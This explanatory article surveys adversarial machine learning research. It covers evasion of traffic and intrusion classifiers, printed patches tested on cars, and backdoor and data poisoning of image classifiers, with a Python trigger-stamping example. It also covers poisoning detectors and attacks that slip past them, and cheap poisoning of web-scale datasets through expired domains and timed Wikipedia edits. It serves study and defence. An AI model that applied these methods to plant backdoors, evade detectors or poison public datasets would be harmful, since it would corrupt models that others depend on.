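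Silva and colleagues also combine the results into a robustness score out of 100, which discounts unrealistic examples. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unrepaired image attacks and 13 against the attacks that fit the data. A tester who used only the image attacks and then discounted the invalid results would have judged a very weak model robust.

The rules in this test cover only the format of the data. A2PM could change a connection's protocol and state, and the researchers didn't check whether an intrusion would still work afterwards, so the 84.5% is probably too high for a real intruder. *CaFA* (2025) goes further by extracting rules from the data itself and using a solver to repair examples that break them. It still often finds adversarial examples against neural networks.

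*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) limits the attacker to changes a sender can make. A censor identifies applications from the first 30 packets of a connection, and the evader tries to make a blocked application look like a particular allowed one. The evader can only pad and delay packets, adding at most 30% more data and 50% more time. It can't query the censor, so it trains on a substitute model and relies on the attack also working against the censor's classifier.

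When the evader could see all 30 packets before altering any of them, it succeeded on average 82.0% of the time on VPN traffic and 81.8% on mobile traffic. In a live connection, where it has to send each packet before seeing the next, its success rate dropped to 33.2% on VPN traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic. The padding and delay limits were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from not knowing the later packets. Wu and colleagues describe the higher figures as an upper bound, and the lower ones are a better guide to an operator's present risk.

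Following the rules greatly weakens an attack designed for images, but it weakens an attack designed for the data much less. Knowing future data can affect an attack's success even more than following the rules does.

### How a printed patch survives the road

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign can change that area by any amount but can't alter the rest of the scene. The camera sees the patch at sizes, angles and light levels that the attacker doesn't control, so a pattern made for one photograph tends to fail in others.

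The usual remedy is to optimise the patch over many simulated views at once. The attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

(average over views t of L(f(t(p)), goal)) + λ · N(p)

t(p) is a picture of the sign with the patch p on it, after random changes in size, angle, brightness and background, and f is the detector. L is low when the detector makes the mistake the attacker wants. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the penalty's weight. At each step, the attacker draws new views, averages their gradients (the EOT method that testers use on randomised defences) and adjusts the patch.

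A good average score can hide cases where the detector misses the sign. In the invented example below, each number is the detector's score for a stop sign minus the threshold for reporting it, so a negative number means the detector misses the sign.

| Patch | At 25 metres | At 15 metres | At 8 metres | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

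The optimisation selects patch A because it has the lower average, although the detector still finds the sign at 25 metres. Whether that one detection matters depends on how the car uses it.

### Patches against commercial cars

Early physical experiments tested detectors on their own, outside a car's full system. RP2, a 2018 attack, used printed stickers or posters to hide stop signs from a detector. Its reported success rate was 63.5% against the detector it was optimised for, and 18.9% when the patches were used against another model.

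In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested RP2 and two later attacks on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. These were the only attacks whose inventors had shown, in the physical world, that a method of hiding a sign from one model could also hide it from another. None of the inventors had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and made the patches on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards a patched stop sign or 25 mph sign three times, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

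| Attack | Transfer success its inventors reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The attack that did best in the laboratory never worked. Each combination worked either all three times or never, so 6.67% isn't the chance of success on a given drive. An attacker who could try patches on the same model of car beforehand would know which ones to use.

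Wang and colleagues found that some cars remember signs that are no longer visible, which is one likely reason for the failures. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reported the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the patch succeeds at each with an independent probability of 90%, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. The same memory helps fake signs, since one that fools the detector with a probability of only 10% at each of the ten moments will be detected at least once in 65% of approaches. When the researchers took this memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even with white-box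 access.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop signs, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors probably explains much of the rest. The test also covers only low speed and sunny afternoons. At normal speed a car has less time to detect the sign, which could help the attacker, but the camera also gets a less steady view of the patch.

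### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics argue that much of this research assumes a kind of attacker who is rare in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to produce adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. Outsiders don't have the detector's gradients and usually can't query it, while simple blind changes need no knowledge of the model. On this view, most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

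The documented incidents mostly support the critics. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, for example, showed no sign of optimisation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It repeatedly objects that academics carried out the attack without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same for gain. This evidence is incomplete because successful attackers rarely publish their methods, and a victim may not be able to tell how an attacker chose the changes to a file.

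Small-norm attacks measure the worst case within a budget. If no change within that budget fools a classifier, then no lazy or random one does either, and a gradient attack can find in minutes a weakness that a spammer might find after months of trial and error. But cropping or masking a logo changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so robustness at that budget guarantees nothing against the phishing pages. The worst case is more informative for network traffic, because a limit on padding and delay describes what a sender can really do. The problem with much image research is therefore the choice of norm more than the use of gradients.

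Gradient attacks also become practical when the model is public. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, agree that such attacks are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but found an exception in Gmail. Google used a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment, so that it could send the file to the right malware scanner. It had published the weights of the version Gmail ran. With Google's permission, and sending malware only to themselves, the researchers changed 13 bytes in each file and made Magika misidentify the type in 90% of cases. The file could then go to a scanner for the wrong type. They also showed that some samples could evade the whole pipeline.

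The number of bytes changed doesn't really limit a malware author, who can rewrite an entire file as long as it still does its job. Nasr and colleagues use it only to compare how hard different models are to fool. They then developed a defence that keeps a small set of secrets from the attacker, who must either transfer an attack from another model or query the defended one. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled the defended model 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran that test themselves, and an outside team might succeed more often. Google has still deployed the defence in Gmail, reasoning that the classifier only has to stop being the easiest part of the system to attack.

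## Planting a backdoor in an image classifier

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can plant a weakness during training instead of searching the finished model for one. To exploit it later, the attacker only has to add a pre-chosen mark to an image, which requires no gradients or queries.

### One poisoning from start to finish

Suppose a company trains a network on 50,000 small colour photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker can change 500 of them (1%), perhaps by editing web pages from which the company copies images. The attacker chooses a trigger, here a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner, and a target class, here "truck". The attacker then picks 500 photographs at random from the other nine classes, stamps the square on each and changes the label to "truck".

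```python
target = 9
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
picked = rng.choice(np.where(y_train != target)[0], 500, replace=False)
x_train[picked, :, -3:, -3:] = 1.0
y_train[picked] = target

# after training as usual
stamped = x_test[y_test != target].copy()
stamped[:, :, -3:, -3:] = 1.0
print("attack success:",
      (classifier.predict(stamped).argmax(axis=1) == target).mean())
```

The truck class now has 5,500 images, and 9% of them show a frog, a ship or something else with a white square. The company trains a network as usual and tests it on 10,000 clean images. Its accuracy is 92.9%, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the original data. The difference is ten images, and two training runs on unpoisoned data often differ by more.

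The attacker stamps the square on the 9,000 test images that don't show trucks, and the network classifies 8,550 of them as trucks, an attack success rate of 95%. The rate excludes images of trucks because the network should classify them as trucks anyway. A careful tester also runs the stamped images through a clean network. If that network classifies 90 of them as trucks, one percentage point of the 95% is not due to the poison.

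In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) ran an attack of this size. They stamped 500 images from one CIFAR-10 class with a trigger, sometimes as small as a single pixel, and added them to another class under that class's label. In their eight main experiments, the attack succeeded 89.8% to 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 92.3% to 92.8%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. With 250 images, the success rate was 74.2% to 99.8%. In one experiment, the network trained on clean data put 8% of the triggered images in the target class.

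The linear classifier with weights (2, −3, 1, 1.5) shows why such a small share of the data is enough. Suppose it gets a fifth input for the corner pixel, which is 0 in every clean image, with a starting weight of 0. The input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3) belongs to class B and scores −1.05. The attacker sets its corner pixel to 1 and labels it A. The model gives class A a probability of 0.26, so the slope for the fifth weight is (0.26 − 1) × 1 = −0.74, and a training step of size 0.2 raises that weight by 0.15. Clean images have a 0 there, so their slope for this weight is zero and they never lower it. Once the weight passes 1.05, the stamp alone makes the model classify this input as A. The poisoned image also shifts the other four weights in the wrong direction, but the many correctly labeled images outweigh that effect, so accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

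### The BadNets experiments

Tran and colleagues trace backdoors in deep networks to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker in *BadNets* has more power than the one above because the user pays the attacker to train the network. The attacker can change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, as long as the network passes the user's accuracy check.

The first experiments used handwritten digits, with a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the classifier read every digit as the next one up, which succeeded on over 99% of images with the trigger.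 They report success with 10% of the training set poisoned, though in some runs they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged.

Gu and colleagues then trained detectors on US traffic signs, using as the trigger a sticker the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each detector misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The bomb reduced accuracy on clean images the most, from an average of 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed that larger drop. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

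The backdoor partly survived retraining. After the last layers of a poisoned network trained on US traffic signs were retrained on clean images of Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with stickers. Some neurons fired only when a sticker was present. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 before handing over the network lowered accuracy on Swedish signs with stickers to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images to 68.3%.

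### Poisoning without a trigger

The simplest alternative is to flip labels without changing the images. Random flipping noticeably lowers accuracy on clean images and requires poisoning far more than 1% of the data. Among the models that Khan and Abusaqer trained on pictures of clothing, a linear support vector machine lost the most accuracy, falling from 76.7% to 70.1% with 10% of the labels flipped and to 70.7% with 20% flipped. The extra flipped labels can't really have improved the model, so differences of about a point in that single-seed study are probably noise.

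Poisoned training data does more damage when the attacker chooses it carefully. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary midway between their closest examples. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to find the single training point that damages such a model most. Suppose class A has training examples at 1 and 2 on a line and class B has examples at 5 and 6, so the boundary is at 3.5. The attacker adds one point labelled B and measures the damage on five other examples, with class A at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0 and class B at 4.5 and 5.5.

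| Position of the added point | New boundary | Mistakes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 3.6 | 2.80 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 2.20 | 2 |

This is a two-level optimisation problem:

max over x_c of E(w\*), where w\* = argmin over w of L(D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, w)

The inner level is training, which finds the weights w\* that minimise the loss L on the clean data D plus the attacker's point x_c with its label y_c. The outer level moves x_c to raise the error E on the other examples. The attacker needs to know how the trained model changes when the point moves, and a formula gives this for a support vector machine. In the example, moving the point left by 1 moves the boundary left by 0.5.

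The same two levels describe an attack on one chosen input, or target, such as a photograph of a plane that the attacker wants the network to classify as a frog. The outer level minimises the trained model's loss on that photograph with the label "frog". For a deep network, solving the inner level once takes a whole training run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, describe avoiding this by holding most of the network fixed or by approximating the gradients.

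Feature collision holds the network's early layers fixed. These layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer picks a class. The attacker starts from a real frog photograph b and looks for the poison x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features and t is the target, the photograph of the plane. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the plane's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's. The four-input classifier's score can stand in for f. Suppose the base scores −1.05 and the target 0.95. With β = 0 the poison reaches the target's score, with an L2 change of 0.50. With β = 16.25 it covers only half the gap, with a change of 0.25. In a deep network with many pixels, a much smaller change to each pixel can be enough. The label "frog" is still right, so this is clean-label poisoning. When the victim trains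 the last layer, it learns that features like these mean "frog", and the plane ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

Gradient matching suits networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker computes the gradient that training would follow if the plane were in the data with the label "frog", then makes small pixel changes to real frog images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. To do this, the attacker minimises one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the wanted gradient is (−0.4, 0.3) and the poisoned frog images give (−0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. Training on these images then moves the weights almost as if the plane had been mislabelled.

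ART implements trigger stamping, feature collision, gradient matching, the attack on support vector machines, and several clean-label backdoors. Label flipping doesn't seem to have its own class, but it can be done in one line of code.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to find stamped and mislabelled images without any data known to be clean. ART has included it since version 0.3. The idea is that the poisoned network calls a real truck and a stamped frog "truck" for different reasons, and that the difference is visible inside the network. The method has five steps:

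1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the final layer uses to pick a class.
3. Split the activations by label, so that the 5,500 "trucks" form one group.
4. Reduce each image's activations to about ten numbers, because distances mean little in thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues found independent component analysis (ICA) better for this than the more common principal component analysis.
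5. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.

In the invented example, k-means might split the trucks into clusters of 5,005 and 495. But it always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the smaller one is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this.

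Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes the least computation. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while poisoned classes split into one cluster with nearly all the clean images and another with nearly all the poisoned ones. A cluster with 9% of the trucks is therefore suspicious. ART's default rule, `smaller`, marks the smaller cluster of every class as poison, whatever its size, so a tester who deletes everything it marks could lose a large part of a clean dataset.

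The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each image, it is the average distance to the other cluster minus the average distance to the image's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold separates all the poisoned classes from all the clean ones.

The most reliable test in their experiments was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify those images. The defender divides the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. Most of their experiments drew the poison from a single class, though, and the ratio is less dependable when the poison comes from many. Suppose the new network classifies 60 of the 495 suspects as trucks, their given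 label, and spreads the other 435 evenly over nine classes, about 48 in each. The ratio is 60/48 = 1.25, so the poison passes as clean.

On digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poison from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. The defender can then delete the poison and retrain, or relabel it and continue training. Continuing took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 through the full data for retraining. All these tests used a lot of poison, at least 10% of a class.

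### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' own detector, the spectral signature, uses a ranking instead of clusters. For each label, the defender averages the features of all images with that label and subtracts the average from each. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the direction v along which the images vary most. Each image gets the score

s = ((r − r̄) · v)²

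where r is its features and r̄ is the average. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

Suppose the 500 stamped images lie 10 units from the 5,000 real trucks along v. The average of all 5,500 is 0.9 units from the trucks and 9.1 from the stamped images. Squaring these distances gives typical scores of 0.8 and 83. Tran and colleagues proved that the ranking works if the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. With ε at 9%, the guarantee requires the groups to be about 8σ apart. With only 50 stamped images, it requires about 25σ, so it is weakest for small amounts of poison. In practice, the method seems to work with less separation. A rough calculation from their published statistics for planes labelled as birds puts the two groups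 only about 4σ apart, and the method still removed nearly all the poison.

In each of the eight main experiments with 500 poisoned images, at most seven of those images survived the deletion. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. More poison survived where the backdoor was weaker. In the attack with 250 poisoned images and a 74.2% success rate, 57 poisoned images remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of the stamped images.

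The defender doesn't know the target class and has to guess how many images the attacker poisoned. The algorithm therefore deletes one and a half times the guessed number from every class, which here means deleting 7,500 of 50,500 images to remove 500 poisoned ones. This did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 but might on a smaller dataset.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the score, applying it to federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data. It leaves out the square and flags images that score far above the average. This is risky because v and −v are equally valid results of the decomposition, and the wrong one gives the poisoned images the lowest scores.

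### Attacks that get past the detectors

Chen and colleagues argued that there was no obvious way to evade their detector, because a stamped stop sign still activates the network much as other stop signs do, even if it is mislabeled. In a clean-label backdoor, however, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images of trucks and keeps their correct labels, so the poisoned images resemble others in their class.

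Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested four such backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and 9,000 triggered test images, as in the invented example. Narcissus optimises its trigger on a substitute model. The three Wicked attacks stamp an existing trigger on carefully selected images of the target class. SPECTRE is a later detector that, like spectral signatures, scores how far each image deviates from its class. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

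| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Activation clustering had no effect on the three Wicked attacks. It stopped Narcissus but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 90.2%. Han and colleagues didn't test plain spectral signatures, but SPECTRE's results suggest, though only indirectly, that the Wicked attacks would get past those too.

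Subtle triggers can also make poisoned images hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated in feature space. Tran and colleagues had more success with small triggers, so the separation probably depends on how thoroughly the network has learned the backdoor. An attacker who also trains the network, as in BadNets, can add a loss term that penalises differences between the activations of poisoned and clean images. ART includes an attack of this kind, called adversarial embedding. It makes both detectors less effective because they rely on those differences.

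### What happens when the training recipe changes

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt four clean-label attacks in roughly their original set-ups and then changed one thing at a time. When the victim added random flips and crops to the training images, as most people do, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, fell from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack would be a poor way to hide a real object that a camera sees from many angles. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were also too distorted to recognise.

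They then set common rules, limiting pixel changes to 8/255 and choosing images at random. In the transfer tests, the victim trains only the last layer on top of a pretrained network, which the attacker may or may not know. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Rebuilt original set-up | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
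| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | n/a | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | n/a | n/a | n/a | 26% |

The bullseye polytope attack places the target near the centre of the surrounding poisoned images, and the hidden-trigger attack never shows its trigger in the training data. Only gradient matching had much success against a network trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's budget, because success varied with the size of the dataset even when that percentage stayed at 1%.

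Gradient matching did much better in later tests. Xu and colleagues ran it on 100 test photographs of planes, aiming for each of the nine other classes, and it succeeded 78.9% of the time on average. Their attacker knew the network's design, whereas the 26% is an average over three designs, only one of which the attacker knew. That probably explains much of the gap.

They also argue that such averages hide too much variation. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. To predict which combinations would succeed, they trained 100 networks on unpoisoned data for 40 passes each and counted how often the networks classified each photograph correctly during training. The attack worked 47.3% of the time on the planes that networks learned most consistently, against 93.8% on the least consistent.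 But this count separates extremes better than it ranks ordinary photographs. On 200 random targets, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for gradient matching. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, the least consistent photographs were sometimes the hardest to poison.

Xu and colleagues want researchers to report results on the hardest targets. Those results are a fair test of a new attack, but a defender should worry more about easy targets, since a real attacker may be able to choose the target.

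Crude backdoors with wrong labels are much less sensitive to how they are set up. The white square that Khan and Abusaqer used worked on nearly every stamped image, and raising the share of poison from 5% to 20% made little difference. Tran and colleagues got similar results with a deep network on CIFAR-10. But anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. If 1% of a dataset is mislabelled, a random sample of 500 images will contain about five bad ones, and the chance that it contains none is under 1%. Clean-label poison is harder to catch this way. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered pixels but left the labels correct.

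### SAGE: cleaning with a few known poisons

SAGE, the cleaning method that Han and colleagues propose, assumes that somebody has already found a few poisoned images. Its default reference set on CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, which are two confirmed clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into 256 numbers and compares images by the cosine of the angle between them. Each suspect image then gets the score

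g = Σ e^(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ e^(τ·sⱼ)

where sⱼ is its similarity to reference image j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant τ sets how strongly the closest references dominate. SAGE deletes the image if g is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10 and an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the two poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.2 to the other eighteen. Its score is 0.80, so SAGE deletes it. Another image, with similarities of 0.7 to both poisons, 0.8 to the clean images of its class and 0.2 to the rest, scores 0.26, so SAGE keeps it. SAGE doesn't train anything on the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them. Training the network takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

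SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, while deleting 769 to 995 images. These attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of over 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half the poisons, but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

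In the gradient matching tests, clean accuracy dropped from about 95% to 90% with SAGE, which is odd because SAGE removes less than 2% of the data. Deep k-NN, another defense, removed only about 200 images and lost just as much accuracy. The defended and undefended networks therefore probably weren't trained in the same way, so the drop is weak evidence of how SAGE affects accuracy.

SAGE did less well against the clean-label backdoors. The attack success rate fell to 13.1% for Narcissus, 27.2% for Wicked-BadNets, 34.0% for Wicked-SIG and 46.2% for Wicked-Blended, which means the last backdoor still worked on nearly half of stamped images. SAGE did far better than activation clustering on the three Wicked attacks, and kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%. FLARE, another recent cleaner, cut attack success to between 4.5% and 10.2%, but its networks classified only about half of clean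 images correctly.

Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part of using SAGE. With 1% of the data poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poison would have to check about 200 images to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of them, as the annotators did, would have to check about 1,400. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They didn't test what happens if a poison gets into the clean examples by mistake.

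The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows about SAGE. They point out that such an attacker could make the poisons differ from one another, so that finding two would reveal little about the rest, though this would probably weaken the attack. The Wicked attacks may already benefit from something similar, since they kept more of their strength against SAGE than Narcissus did, even though nobody designed them to beat it.

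## Web datasets that outsiders can change

The backdoor example assumed that an attacker could alter 500 of a company's training images. Most research on poisoning makes a similar assumption and studies what the attacker can do next. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could get altered examples into a large public dataset. They found two ways, and estimated that one would have cost about $60.

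### A dataset that consists of links

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million images with captions, which researchers use to train models that connect pictures with text. LAION, the organisation behind it, doesn't distribute the images. It publishes a list of their web addresses, each with a caption that its software took from the web page. Publishers of such lists cite storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for not distributing the images. Carlini (2023) says in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the research, that the images in a dataset of five billion aren't distributed either.

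Each user runs a downloader, a program that visits every address on the list and saves whatever image it finds there. Suppose the list pairs an address with the caption "homemade apple pie". Someone who downloads the dataset in the month it comes out gets a photograph of a pie. Two years later the site may have shrunk the photograph, deleted it or replaced it with something else, but the caption on the list will not have changed.

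Such changes are common. Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), a similar list from 2018, started with 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were exact copies of the originals.

### Buying an expired domain

A website's owner rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, the name expires and anyone can buy it. The buyer then decides which images to serve at the old addresses, and every later download of the dataset includes them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who train on the dataset get different images from the ones its compilers saw. The attacker can't change the captions, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the images.

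The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and worked out how many images an attacker could control on a limited budget. The table shows six of the datasets, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
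|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on cheap expired domains, because collecting the dataset took nearly a year and some of the domains collected earliest had lapsed.

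At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for at most $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers estimated the $60 from price lists and never served anyone an altered image.

They did buy six expired domains from each dataset to find out how often people still downloaded it. Their server logged the requests and answered "not found", so a downloader simply skipped those images. A page on each domain explained the study and offered the name back to its former owner, but nobody asked for one. To count as a download, a single internet address had to request at least 90% of the images the researchers controlled in that dataset, and at least half of its requests had to be for such images. By this strict rule, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (They give the length of the count as six months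 in one place and twelve in another.)

Researchers also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison these datasets, meaning domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a company that was holding the name for resale and served an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one changed image, so they could have missed a careful attacker.

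### What 1,000 swapped images can do

To see whether so few images would change a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. A CLIP model turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar numbers. It can then classify a picture by finding the class name whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

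The attacker can't write captions but can choose among those already on the list. To make the model label a certain photograph "apple", the researchers picked 1,000 images on domains available to buy whose captions contained the word "apple", and replaced every one with that photograph. The model was therefore trained on the photograph paired with many captions about apples. They did this for ten photographs, each with its own target class, and the attack worked on six. In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged nine of them. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten targets in a test cost less than $1,000 in total.

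With only ten targets, a 60% result is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The method is also crude, because a program that removes duplicate images would probably catch 1,000 copies of one photograph. The researchers didn't test whether varied copies work as well.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site and publishes complete copies, called snapshots, to download instead. Many language models learn from these snapshots. Anyone can edit an article, but when volunteers catch malicious edits, they undo about half of them within five minutes.

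In front-running, the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it, leaving volunteers little time to undo the change. An edit captured this way stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer undoes it in the live article minutes later. The snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order and at a similar pace each time, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one.

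Carlini and colleagues used public records to estimate how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. They made no edits themselves because they thought it unethical to vandalise an encyclopedia for an experiment. Most of their predictions of when an article would be copied into a snapshot were within 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed, which were uncertain by about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

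The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia is more useful when read as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot, because the formula behind it averages the chance of success over all articles. An attacker who edited 1,000 articles would then get about 65 edits into the snapshot. Altering 6.5% of the whole site is unlikely, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, which biases the estimate upward, but they also assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever a snapshot time was uncertain and allowed only one attempt per article, which biases it downward.

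### Hashes and delays

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. To stop split-view poisoning, the publisher adds the hash of each image to the list. The downloader computes the hash of each image it receives and discards the image if the hashes don't match.

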